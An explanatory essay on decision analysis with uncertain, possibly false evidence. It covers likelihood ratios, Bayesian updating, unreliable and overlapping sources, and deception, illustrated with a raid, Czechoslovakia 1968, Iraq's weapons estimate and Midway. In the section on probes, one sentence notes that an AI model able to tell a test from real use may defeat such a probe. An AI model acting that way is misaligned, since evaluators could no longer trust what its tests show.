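# Committing to high-stakes action on indirect evidence that may be false

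## Acting on a claim that may be false

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between courses of action whose results are uncertain. The analyst lists the options and their possible results, assigns each result a value and a probability, and uses these to compare the options. The method is especially relevant to large decisions that rest on a claim nobody can verify beforehand. For example, a commander orders a raid on a house where the wanted man may not be, an admiral sends a fleet to meet an attack that his staff inferred from decoded messages, or a company releases an AI system because the system passed its tests.

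Suppose intelligence officers suspect that a wanted man is living in a walled compound, and their commander can raid it or hold back. Using invented values, a raid is worth +100 if the man is there. If he is not, soldiers have broken into a stranger's home, perhaps with deaths on both sides, and the raid is worth −150. Holding back is worth 0 either way.

*The claim* is the statement that must be true for the action to be right, in this case "the target is in the compound", and p is its probability. Direct evidence would be an observation of the thing claimed, such as an officer seeing the man and recognising him. The commander has only indirect evidence, meaning signs from which his officers infer the claim, such as weekly visits from a courier who once worked for the man and curtains that stay drawn on one floor. Often the direct observation comes only with the action itself, since the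 surest way to learn who is in the house is to go in.

Evidence that fits a claim can also fit its rivals, so its strength depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this strength by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help at all. Suppose drawn curtains have a probability of 0.9 if the target lives in the house and 0.6 if another household does. The ratio is 1.5, so the curtains are weak evidence. If the courier's visits have a probability of 0.8 with the target present and 0.1 without him, the ratio is 8, and the visits are strong evidence. In the real search for Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, much of the evidence would also have suited a drug dealer or a rich recluse, as *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and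 Zeckhauser, 2013) observes.

### Putting a number on a belief

The commander cannot get p by counting. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and Kelly, 1977), a manual written with funding from the Pentagon's research agency and the US Navy, describes two familiar ways to find a probability. A flight attendant who has heard 30 of 50 passengers ask for chicken can put the chance that the next one will at 0.6, and each face of a well-made die has one chance in six. Neither method is much use to a manager, who rarely meets exactly the same event repeatedly or a set of outcomes he can show to be equally likely. The handbook therefore uses *subjective probability*, a person's degree of belief in the claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

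People often protest that they have no such number. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer with a thought experiment about whether a foreign leader will fall by the end of the year, which can be applied to the compound with little change. An analyst can try to win a valuable prize by betting either that the target is in the compound or that she will draw a red marble from an urn holding 30 red and 70 black. If she prefers to bet on the compound, her subjective probability, p, is at least 0.3. If she switches to the urn when the mix is 80 red and 20 black, her p is at most 0.8. If adjusting the mix further shows that she is indifferent between the bets at 70 red and 30 black, her p is 0.7. Both bets must pay out at the same time, or a preference for getting the prize early would distort the answer.

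The betting experiment shows only that a belief formed on ambiguous evidence still has a strength that can be expressed as a number. The 0.7 describes how confident the analyst is, and a colleague with the same file may honestly arrive at 0.5. Writing the numbers down shows this difference without implying that either of them has measured anything about the house.

With p in hand, the commander can work out the *expected value* of each option, which is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

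expected value of raiding = 100p − 150(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, raiding gives 70 − 45 = +25 and holding back gives 0, so he should raid. At p = 0.5, raiding gives −25, so he should hold back. The two options break even at p = 0.6.

Barclay and colleagues use a substitution argument to defend choosing by averages even when a gamble will happen only once. Suppose gamble A pays $7,000 on heads and nothing on tails, while gamble B pays $4,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. A cautious person might value $4,000 in hand the same as an 84 percent chance of $7,000, and $1,000 the same as a 50 percent chance of $7,000. Replacing each of B's prizes with the lottery she values equally turns B into a 67 percent chance of $7,000, the average of 84 and 50. A remains a 50 percent chance of $7,000, so if she wants the money she should choose B, even though A pays $1,000 more on average. The argument does not depend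 on repeating the gamble, but she must accept the substitutions, and the averaged numbers must measure what the prizes are worth to her, since averaging dollars would favor A.

The raid's payoffs must be read the same way. A commander who assigns +100 to a successful raid, −150 to a failed one and 0 to holding back must consider a raid with a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of failure exactly as good as holding back. If he finds that gamble appalling, −150 is too small a penalty for breaking into the wrong house, and he should make it more negative.

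### Two errors, and the price of certainty

Two options and two states of the world make four possible results.

| | The target is there | The target is not there |
|---|---|---|
| **Raid** | +100 | −150 (error: acting on a false claim) |
| **Hold back** | 0 (error: failing to act on a true claim) | 0 |

The second error is easy to overlook because it scores 0, the same as rightly leaving a stranger alone, but the commander has missed a result worth 100. The zero also assumes that the man does no further harm. If he would go on to organise attacks, the lower left cell should be negative, because holding back would allow that harm as well as miss the gain from a raid.

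A commander might feel that the responsible course is to do nothing until he is sure. But doing nothing is one of the two options in the table, and it has an expected value like the other. At p = 0.9 the raid is worth 90 − 15 = +75, and a rule of never acting without certainty gives up that 75 for 0. Someone who keeps to the rule at every probability short of 1 is treating the failed raid as infinitely worse than the missed one. Few people who say "wait until we know" would sign up to that if they saw it written out. (Waiting a week for a particular report that will probably arrive is a different proposal, and sometimes a good one.)

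Barclay and colleagues work through a case in which every option has a downside, written as a dialogue between a naval commander and a consultant. An unidentified aircraft flies straight at a ship, the USS Herringbone, while it is bombarding a shore. The aircraft may be an enemy on a bombing run, or a damaged friendly plane whose pilot means to ditch nearby and be rescued. No enemy aircraft has yet attacked a ship in this conflict, and the commander puts the chance that this one is an enemy at 15 percent. He values the possible outcomes in millions of "equivalent dollars", a single scale that combines lives, equipment, political reaction and morale.

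Firing on a friend comes to −8.0 on that scale, after allowing for the chance that the crew misses, and firing on an enemy comes to +2.2. Holding fire is worth 0 if the plane is friendly. It is worth −11.7 if the plane is hostile, because an enemy whom nobody shoots at has a 35 percent chance of hitting the ship. Weighting by 85 and 15 percent gives:

- fire: 0.85 × (−8.0) + 0.15 × 2.2 = −6.5
- hold fire: 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (−11.7) = −1.8

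The commander remarks that he seems to lose whichever option he picks. On average he does, but he has to choose one. He would hold fire, because the expected loss is smaller.

The ship's captain held fire. The aircraft was an enemy, it bombed the ship, and eight men died. The consultant still concludes that the captain decided correctly, provided his values and probabilities were like the commander's. On the commander's figures, the chance that holding fire would end with a bomb on the ship was only about 5 percent (0.15 × 0.35). Similarly, the invented raid has an expected value of +50 at p = 0.8, but one such raid in five still breaks down the wrong door. Judging the order by that result would be outcome bias, a common mistake.

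### Where the method came from

The method grew partly out of operations research in the Second World War, when scientists helped the armed services think through badly defined problems, and partly out of a dispute among statisticians over whether a personal judgment can count as a probability. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that he taught the standard frequency-based techniques at Columbia University in the 1950s but gradually stopped believing in them, because they had so little to do with making decisions. He kept his change of mind to himself because his colleagues fiercely opposed judgmental probabilities.

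In 1957 Harvard made Raiffa an offer, and at its business school he met Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar whom the school had asked to teach statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer had read the classic statistics texts on his own and decided that they had the subject wrong, and that uncertainty should be studied together with the business decision it affected. The two published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. Raiffa drew problems as trees of choices and chance events for students with little mathematics, and from 1964 he taught a course called "decision analysis".

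Ronald Howard, an engineer who moved from MIT to Stanford, came up with the same name independently. Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, describe a seminar for General Electric executives at which a participant asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. He replied "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the term to 1963. Howard contributed as much to practice as to theory. He and a group at the Stanford Research Institute used the method with clients, and in one study the group examined whether the US government should seed hurricanes to weaken them.

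Barclay and colleagues, who worked for a firm that supplied the method to defence agencies, report that the agencies adopted it quickly after 1970. They describe one analysis that ranked aircraft and other intelligence-collection systems by the value of the intelligence each collected, so that officials could cut the budget for airborne collection where it would do least damage. They also set an exercise on the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, in which an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 20 on an invasion within the year and revises them after each newspaper report.

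### What it promises

Raiffa's 1968 textbook, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, offers a way for a person to choose consistently with his own judgments and preferences. They add that decision theory can ensure neither a correct choice nor a good outcome. If the commander believes p is 0.7 and accepts the payoffs, holding back is inconsistent with what he has already accepted. He can use the arithmetic to find that inconsistency, but not to determine whether the man is in the house.

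A consistent calculation also doesn't correct bad inputs. When Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students collected judgments from engineers and marketing specialists, they asked for ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time. The ranges contained it about a third of the time. The experts were overconfident, and a consistent calculation carries that error into the decision. Suppose that the claims to which an analyst gives 0.8 turn out true only half the time. The raid then looks worth +50 but is really worth −25. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the subjective school, answered complaints of this kind by saying, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." He was partly right, because a commander who refuses to state a probability still acts on one, and nobody else can see it to correct it.

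Some inputs matter less than they seem to. In the Herringbone dialogue, the commander complains that the numbers are falsely precise, so the consultant varies them. Firing becomes the better option when the probability that the aircraft is an enemy reaches about 37 percent, and this threshold barely moves as the chance of shooting the aircraft down ranges from 50 to 100 percent. Cutting the weight on political reaction to a quarter lowers the threshold to 34 percent. The commander's own estimate was 15 percent, so he would hold fire in every version.

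Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, reports the harder objections that breaking a problem into parts can distort it or exclude considerations too soft to score, and that a formal analysis may make a decision with bad aims look respectable. He still judged decision analysis the most effective decision method yet proposed. More accurate calculation wouldn't resolve either objection, but the table does help show where people disagree. An officer who opposes the raid because he thinks p is 0.4 needs different evidence from one who accepts 0.7 but thinks −150 is far too mild.

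Before the raid, the analyst estimates p from the indirect evidence, then allows for the chance that someone planted it, since forged evidence can look real. She tells the commander the resulting probability and how far more evidence might move it. He uses the payoffs to set the *action threshold*, the probability of the claim above which raiding has a higher expected value than holding back. He needs this threshold to tell whether waiting is worthwhile, because new evidence would change his decision only if it moved p across the threshold. If the stakes are extreme, he also has to consider whether the analysis itself might be mistaken. Anyone who later judges the decision has to go by what the commander knew when he made it.

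## Estimating the probability from unreliable reports

The analyst studying the compound begins with a rough estimate of how likely the claim is. She should revise it with each new sign, using Bayes' theorem to calculate the change from the sign's likelihood ratio. The theorem comes from an essay by the Reverend Thomas Bayes that was read to the Royal Society in 1763, after his death. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A p of 20 percent is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

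new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If she starts at 20 percent and learns of the courier's visits, which have a ratio of 8, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is two thirds.

The analyst estimates only the two probabilities that make up the ratio, then calculates how likely the target is to be there given the visits instead of judging it directly. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of research he took part in at the CIA, Zlotnick thought this would spare analysts from defending positions they had already taken. Analysts may also learn more from weak evidence by calculating than by relying on unaided judgment. *Theorem for Prediction*, another article the CIA has released, describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students saw a series of drawings and grew more confident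 with each one, but by much less than the theorem justified.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Barclay and colleagues set an exercise on the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in which the analyst's only source is the New York Times. In January 1968, after Alexander Dubcek, a liberal, replaces the Soviet favourite as leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party, the analyst puts the odds of an invasion within a year at 1 to 20. For each later report, he estimates how likely the report would be if an invasion were coming and how likely it would be if none were.

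| Date | Report | Likelihood if invasion | Likelihood if none | Probability of invasion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 6 | (starting estimate) | | | 5% |
| Feb 22 | Brezhnev visits Prague | 0.80 | 0.50 | 7% |
| Apr 21 | Warsaw Pact commander tours allied capitals | 0.95 | 0.40 | 16% |
| May 3 | Dubcek flies to Moscow | 0.80 | 0.40 | 28% |
| May 24 | Pact exercises announced on Czechoslovak soil | 1.00 | 0.10 | 79% |
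| Jun 18 | Commander says only staffs will take part | 0.60 | 0.80 | 74% |
| Jun 30 | Exercises end | 0.30 | 0.80 | 52% |
| Jul 13 | Some Soviet troops leave | 0.30 | 0.60 | 35% |
| Jul 30 | Troops mass in Poland, but talks go calmly | 0.50 | 0.55 | 33% |
| Aug 5 | Soviet press attacks stop | 0.30 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Aug 9 | Pravda warns against liberal ideas | 0.80 | 0.45 | 22% |
| Aug 16 | Press attacks resume | 0.85 | 0.25 | 49% |
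| Aug 18 | Pravda says Prague is losing control | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Aug 19 | Czechoslovak army exercises announced | 1.00 | 0.12 | 97% |

Brezhnev's visit has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.50, or 1.6, which raises the odds from 1:20 to 1:12.5. The announcement of exercises has a ratio of 10 and raises them from 1:2.6 to almost 4:1. Only the ratio in each row matters, so the analyst need not decide whether "the report" means an article's exact wording or its general meaning. A precise wording is less likely under both hypotheses, and the two reductions cancel in the ratio.

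The statement of June 18 is hard to interpret because the Soviet commander had a reason to make it whether or not an invasion was coming. He said that the exercises would involve only command staffs, apparently to quiet rumours that they were aimed at the Prague government. The analyst can't tell whether the statement is propaganda, so he gives it a likelihood of 0.6 if an invasion is coming and 0.8 if not, which lowers the odds of invasion from 3.9 to 1 to about 3 to 1. If he had trusted the Soviet command enough to write 0.1 instead of 0.6, the statement would have lowered them to about 1 to 2.

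Barclay and colleagues chose the likelihoods in 1977, when they knew that Warsaw Pact troops had crossed the border on August 20, the day after the last report, so the final figure of 97 percent may partly reflect hindsight. The last row is the most doubtful. The handbook treats a Czechoslovak army exercise at home, with observers from allied countries, as certain if the Soviets were about to invade and improbable otherwise, and it's hard to see why. With a ratio of 2 in that row instead of 8.3, the final figure is 89 percent, and if the report doesn't favor either hypothesis, the figure stays at 80 percent.

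Zlotnick recognized that such replays test the method only if the likelihoods reflect what analysts made of the evidence at the time. In his example, a large country has been threatening a small neighbour and moves troops to the border. In hindsight the troops look like strong evidence of the invasion that followed. An analyst at the time would have split "no invasion" into two possibilities, severe pressure short of war or nothing drastic. After weeks of warnings and propaganda, only the first of these would still seem credible. An army at the border is nearly as likely under severe pressure as under invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. By the same reasoning, an analyst in May 1968 who already thought Moscow was trying to frighten Prague might have given the exercises a likelihood of 0.7 without an invasion, instead of the handbook's 0.1. His estimated probability of invasion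 after the announcement would then have been about 35 percent instead of 79.

The better test is to use the method before anyone knows the answer, as the CIA's Office of Political Research did in the mid-1970s. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the office's regular reports on the chance of war between Israel and its neighbours, between China and the Soviet Union, and in Vietnam. Most items of evidence changed the estimate very little. In one simplified example, an Israeli minister calls the economy one of "war and scarcity". An analyst thinks this statement is 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it is not, so a 10 percent probability of attack rises to 12 percent. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuitions did, and no hostilities followed. The method therefore has a good record in quiet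 periods, but it is unclear whether it would have warned of a war, because none of these wars broke out while the office was watching for them.

Schweitzer's office also had to decide how long to keep old evidence. A government's assurance in June is weaker evidence of its policy in August than of its policy in June, because governments can change their minds. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. The office therefore dropped older ratings and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence.

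### When the report itself may be wrong

The analyst in the Czechoslovakia exercise can assume that Brezhnev really was in Prague. Intelligence officers often can't assume that an event happened, because they have only someone's report of it. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, studied the same difficulty in court trials. When a witness says the defendant was at the scene, a juror has to infer from the statement whether the defendant was there, and from that whether the defendant is guilty. Researchers call reasoning through such a chain *cascaded inference*.

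Suppose, as an invented detail in the compound case, that the target's wife would be living in the house with probability 0.9 if he were there and 0.1 if he were not, so her presence has a likelihood ratio of 9. The analyst hasn't seen her, but an informant reports seeing her. The informant's *hit rate*, the probability that he reports her if she is there, is 0.8. His *false-report rate*, the probability that he reports her if she is not, is 0.2.

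If the target is in the house, either his wife is there and the informant reports her, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or she is elsewhere and he reports her anyway, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total probability of the report is therefore 0.74. If the target is not in the house, the corresponding probabilities are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which add up to 0.26. The report's likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. This is less than a third of the ratio if his wife were known for certain to be there, which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

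Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gives the general rule for the probability of a report. Write a for the probability of the event if the claim is true, b for its probability if the claim is false, h for the hit rate and f for the false-report rate. Dividing the probability of the report in the first case by its probability in the second gives:

likelihood ratio of the report = [ha + f(1 − a)] / [hb + f(1 − b)]

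The ratio can't exceed h / f, which is 4 for this informant, however strong the evidence from the event itself would be. If the wife never lived apart from her husband, so that seeing her would settle the matter, the informant's report that he had seen her would still have a ratio of only 4. Schum and Martin describe such arguments as chains and say that, when the source's accuracy does not depend on anything further up the chain, the argument is no stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is.

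Since the ceiling depends on h / f, a source who misses a lot can still be valuable if he rarely makes false reports. Suppose a second informant notices the wife only 40 percent of the time, but reports her falsely only 2 percent of the time. His report is worth 6.2, more than twice as much as the first man's. An agency that rates its sources by how much they report would probably prefer the first man.

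A report of a rare event can be weak evidence even when the event's likelihood ratio is high. Suppose one of the target's lieutenants visits in a given week with probability 0.09 if the target is there and 0.01 if he is not. The ratio is again 9. But because visits are rare in both cases, most reports of one from a source with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 will be false. The formula gives a ratio of only 1.2, so a report should barely change the analyst's estimate. The ratio of 9 doesn't show how rare the visits are, which is why Schum and Martin insist on keeping the two probabilities separate until the source's credibility has entered the calculation.

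People don't seem to do any of this by instinct. Johnson gave 22 soldiers, newly trained to interpret aerial images, problems with two hypotheses and reports from sources of stated reliability. Like the Michigan students, the soldiers were generally too cautious. But they didn't discount the reports enough as the sources got worse, and with the least reliable sources their odds were mostly higher than the theorem gives. Johnson concluded that they were judging what a report would mean if it were true and then scaling the answer down by the source's reliability. An analyst who did that with the informant would multiply 9 by 0.8 and get 7.2, when the right answer is 2.8.

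The formula assumes that the informant's error rates are the same whether or not the target is in the house, but they often differ. Schum and Martin show that a witness who testifies against his own preference deserves more weight than a neutral one, and an informant paid to say the target is in the house deserves much less.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose that a second report arrives, also saying that the wife is in the house. Its value depends on where it came from. If the second man heard the story from the first, he has added nothing. If he saw her himself, he has added something, though less than the first report did, because both men are describing the same woman. Their combined evidence can never be worth more than certainty that she is there, and that is worth 9. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out the combined ratio for any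 number of unreliable sources reporting on one event, whether they agree or conflict. For two informants with the rates above, starting from a p of 20 percent, the results are:

| What the analyst has | Combined ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| One report that the wife is there | 2.8 | 42% |
| That report and a copy of it | 2.8 | 42% |
| Reports from two men who each saw her | 5.8 | 59% |
| Two reports of unrelated signs, each worth 2.8 | 8.1 | 67% |
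| Certainty that the wife is there | 9 | 69% |

An analyst who mistakes the copy for independent evidence multiplies 2.8 by itself and arrives at 67 percent. Based on one man's word, she has gone from thinking the target is probably somewhere else to thinking the odds are 2 to 1 that he is in the house. A second copy would raise her estimate to 85 percent, well above what she could justify if she had met the wife in person.

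Barclay and colleagues show a trained analyst making this mistake in a made-up case about a country's nuclear weapons program. Part of his evidence concerns scientific activity, which he infers from a fall in publications on high explosives. He then receives another sign of the same activity and treats it as direct evidence about the weapons program. All his evidence together gives a likelihood ratio of 3.81, but the ratio would have been 3.62 if he had known for certain that scientific activity was increasing, so he has given two uncertain signs of the activity more weight than certain knowledge of it would carry. The handbook recommends linking each sign to what it directly indicates and working upwards from there.

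The Czechoslovakia exercise is open to the same objection, which the handbook doesn't raise. The handbook multiplies the ratios of all thirteen reports, which is correct only if the reports are independent of one another whether one assumes an invasion or not. It notes that the exercises announced in May explain what the Pact's commander had been doing in East Berlin in April. If he was there to arrange the exercises, the two reports overlap. The three attacks in the Soviet press between August 9 and August 18 may also have come from a single decision to resume the campaign. Leaving out the April tour and counting only the strongest of the three attacks lowers the final probability from 97 percent to about 69 percent. That correction is probably too harsh, since a campaign that gets fiercer does carry some extra information, but it shows that the way overlapping reports are counted can change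 the estimate a lot.

Schum and Martin tested how well people handle overlapping testimony. When their 20 subjects judged each witness's evidence as a whole, they gave the second of two agreeing witnesses almost exactly the same weight as the first. They also sometimes treated testimony that contradicted an earlier witness as if it supported him. The same people avoided both errors when the researchers asked them about one detail at a time, such as how likely the witness would be to say this if it were untrue, and then used the formula to combine their answers. As a cruder safeguard, Schweitzer's office asked any analyst who thought two items overlapped to rate only one of them.

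Neither safeguard works if the analyst can't see the overlap. If two agencies send her reports with the sources' names removed, she may be unable to tell that both came from the same person.

### The estimate of Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found no such weapons. A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission (2005), concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments before the war. It blamed poor intelligence collection, serious analytical errors, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

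The case that Iraq had biological weapons rested largely on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. Nobody has ever found these laboratories. According to *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (Los Angeles Times, 2005), James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, told the commission that he had known of problems in handling Curveball but not that Curveball was the dominant source for the biological assessments. One officer described a phone call with the CIA's director, George Tenet, that included a warning against relying on Curveball, but Tenet didn't recall the warning. A senior official who knows that a source is unreliable, but not how much of the evidence comes from him, can't discount the conclusion properly, because he treats several rows of the table as separate evidence when they are copies of one row.

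The nuclear case against Iraq relied on a shipment of aluminium tubes. The CIA argued that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted their view and recorded a dissent in the estimate, saying it did not find the evidence of a revived nuclear program compelling. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators have since concluded the tubes were for conventional rockets.

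Everyone in this dispute agreed that Iraq was buying tubes. They disagreed about how likely Iraq would be to buy them if it had no nuclear program, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If Iraq had no other use for such tubes, the purchase was strong evidence of a nuclear program. If it was making rockets that needed them, the purchase was about as likely without a nuclear program as with one, so the ratio was close to 1.

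A judgment like "the tubes are for centrifuges" then became a premise for the next judgment. Analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward, a practice the Senate Intelligence Committee called "layering" in its 2004 report. If a conclusion needs three assumptions to hold, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.51. An analyst who treats each assumption as certain before taking the next step will be sure of a conclusion that has little better than an even chance of being true.

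Whether politics made the errors worse remains in dispute. The commission found that the administration had not pressed analysts to support its conclusions, but, as *No Holds Barred* in Time pointed out, it did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated what they were told. *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, objected that this omission made the commission's advice hard to judge. The commission wanted policymakers to push the agencies harder, which would be the wrong remedy if too much pushing had caused the failure.

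In 2006 the political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain that Iraq had banned weapons, but would not have fundamentally changed their conclusion. Iraq had built and used chemical weapons in the past and had obstructed inspectors for years. Given what was known at the time, it was more plausible that Iraq still had weapons than that it had quietly disarmed and then behaved as though it hadn't.

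For example, suppose an analyst in 2002 estimated from Iraq's record alone that there was a 70 percent probability it had active weapons programs. If she treats Curveball's claims and the tubes as two independent reports that each multiply the odds by 2.8, her estimate rises to 95 percent. If she then realizes that both reports are worthless, it returns to 70 percent, which still justifies saying that Iraq "probably" had active programs.

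But she could have learned more before the war began. *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'*, in The Nation, notes that United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq after the estimate came out and were not finding the weapons and factories that American intelligence had pinpointed. A search that finds nothing is also evidence. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of missing hidden weapons, and were certain to find none where none existed, then finding nothing had a likelihood ratio of 0.5. That lowers a 70 percent probability that the weapons existed to 54 percent, but a 95 percent probability only to 90 percent.

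## Allowing for deception

An inspector who finds no weapons learns less if his hosts knew where he would look. The formulas for unreliable reports cover only honest mistakes, so an analyst who relies on them will be misled when somebody wants her to believe the claim and can influence what she sees.

Suppose eleven honest informants each judge whether the target is in the compound, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently. The majority will be wrong only about 8 percent of the time, because their mistakes tend not to coincide. But if the target's organisation has paid all eleven to point to the wrong house, all eleven will be wrong, and a twelfth informant from the same group would add no useful evidence.

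A deceiver also chooses which sign to show. The analyst gave the courier's visits a likelihood ratio of 8 because couriers rarely visit houses where the target isn't present. If the organisation learns that she watches for couriers, it can send one to such a house every week. The drawn curtains, which she gives little weight, are more trustworthy in one respect, because nobody is likely to have drawn them to mislead her.

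### The limit on evidence that someone could fake

The *deception probability*, d, is the chance, if the claim is false, that someone or something that wants it believed would produce the favourable evidence anyway. Let h be the probability that the sign appears if the claim is true, and f the probability that it appears by accident if the claim is false. When the claim is false, either a deceiver produces the sign, with probability d, or nobody interferes and it appears by accident, with probability (1 − d)f. Therefore:

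likelihood ratio = h / [d + (1 − d)f]

The top can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't be less than d, so the ratio can't exceed 1/d.

For example, a sign might appear 99 percent of the time if the claim is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. Without deception, its ratio is 99. With d = 0.2, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, and the ratio falls to 4.8.

| d | Likelihood ratio | Limit (1/d) | p after the sign, starting from 20% |
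|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | none | 96% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 33% |

The possibility of deception weakens strong evidence most. A d of 0.01 halves this sign's ratio, because a false sign is then as likely to come from a deceiver as from an accident. The same d would lower the curtains' ratio only from 1.5 to 1.49.

The value d is the chance that someone fakes the sign if the claim is false, which is easy to confuse with the overall chance of a trick. If the analyst is already 80 percent sure of the claim and d is 0.2, the overall chance that the claim is false and someone fakes the sign is only 4 percent. The limit is still 5 because d is still 0.2, even though she may feel that a 4 percent risk is too small to bother with. To estimate d, she has to assume the claim is false and ask how likely it is that someone would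 want to mislead her, that they know what she watches, and that they could fake it. If, for example, her answers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, d is their product, 0.2.

Repeating the same test doesn't help if the deceiver passes every time. Two favourable results have a combined ratio of 9,801 without deception, but only 4.9 with d = 0.2. A third lowers the ratio slightly, because a true claim fails this test one time in a hundred. A true claim has about a 20 percent chance of passing 160 times in a row, the same as the chance that a false one has a deceiver behind it. After 160 passes, the ratio is therefore about 1, and the results don't favour either conclusion.

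### Evidence that a deceiver cannot easily produce

Sending a courier to a decoy house costs the organisation only his bus fare, but moving the target's real wife there for months would expose her to the raid it hoped to provoke. If only one deceiver in ten would do that, d for her presence is 0.02 instead of 0.2. The ratio for her presence is 9 without deception, 7.6 when d is 0.02, and 3.2 when d is 0.2.

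A second channel of information also helps if the deceiver might not control it. Suppose the analyst gets the 99-to-1 sign from each of two channels, and a deceiver who controls the first has a 30 percent chance of controlling the second. The combined ratio is about 16, compared with 4.8 for one channel. But if a satellite photograph and a neighbour's report are both based on the same staged scene, the deceiver controls both channels.

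The analyst can also set up a probe, an action of her own that should draw different responses depending on whether the claim is true. It works best when the subject doesn't know it is a test, or doesn't know which response would support the lie. An AI model that can tell a test from real use may defeat such a probe. If a deceiver who fakes the first sign perfectly would fail a disguised probe of the same accuracy nine times in ten, passing both has a ratio of about 49. One disguised probe is therefore far more informative than repeating a test the deceiver recognises any number of times.

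### Midway, 1942

In the spring of 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had to decide where to station his few aircraft carriers. The Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had over 200 ships for an operation that would begin with a feint towards Alaska. He planned to make his main attack on Midway, an American outpost northwest of Hawaii, and ambush the American fleet when it came to help.

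Nimitz depended on radio intelligence to learn of the plan. *A Priceless Advantage*, a U.S. Department of Defense history of the Navy's codebreaking, describes how analysts in Hawaii, Melbourne and Washington studied the pattern of Japanese radio traffic, such as which stations called which and how often, and read parts of the main naval code. Nimitz estimated that they intercepted about 60 percent of the possible messages and decoded 40 percent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total.

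On 7 May the Hawaii centre translated the agenda of a conference on air tactics for an amphibious assault. The next day it identified a new striking force built around four carriers. On 13 May a Japanese ship asked for charts of Hawaiian waters. Messages translated on 18 May showed that aircraft would attack from the northwest, taking off fifty miles from a place the Japanese called "AF".

Analysts in the Pacific had taken AF to be Midway since March, partly because the Japanese used designators beginning with A for American places. Some colleagues in Washington thought AF was a communications station, not a place. Others suggested Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii. A message from Washington on 15 May forecast an offensive against Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in the middle of June.

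Nimitz also considered that the messages might be bait. On 16 May he wrote that he had a fairly good idea of Japanese intentions unless the enemy was using "radio deception on a grand scale". Small-scale deception was possible, because he soon practised it himself. At General Douglas MacArthur's suggestion, a seaplane tender and a cruiser steamed around the Coral Sea exchanging the kind of messages a carrier force would send. Japanese analysts reported to Yamamoto that an American carrier force was still there.

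Two ships could imitate one carrier force for a few days. But the Japanese would have had to do much more to invent the Midway operation. They would have had to write months of consistent messages for fleets, air units and island bases, and move real ships so that American direction finders located them in the positions given in the messages. They would also have had to know that the Americans were reading their code.

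The codebreakers also had a good record. According to the U.S. Navy's *The Battle of Midway Still Teaches the Value of Intelligence, Decisive Action*, Nimitz trusted them because they had correctly predicted Japanese movements before the Battle of the Coral Sea in early May. Japan lost a light carrier in that battle, which would have been a large loss to accept just to make its messages look genuine. This record made a long-running deception hard to believe, though the Japanese could have discovered the leak since then.

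General Delos Emmons, the Army's commander in Hawaii, wanted to defend Oahu. He argued that Nimitz should plan for what the Japanese could do rather than rely on reports of what they intended. This is a serious argument where deception is possible, since a fleet is harder to fake than a message, but the Japanese could attack more places than Nimitz could defend. Nimitz assigned Captain James Steele to review the intelligence and argue against it at every opportunity. Steele never gave him enough reason to change his mind.

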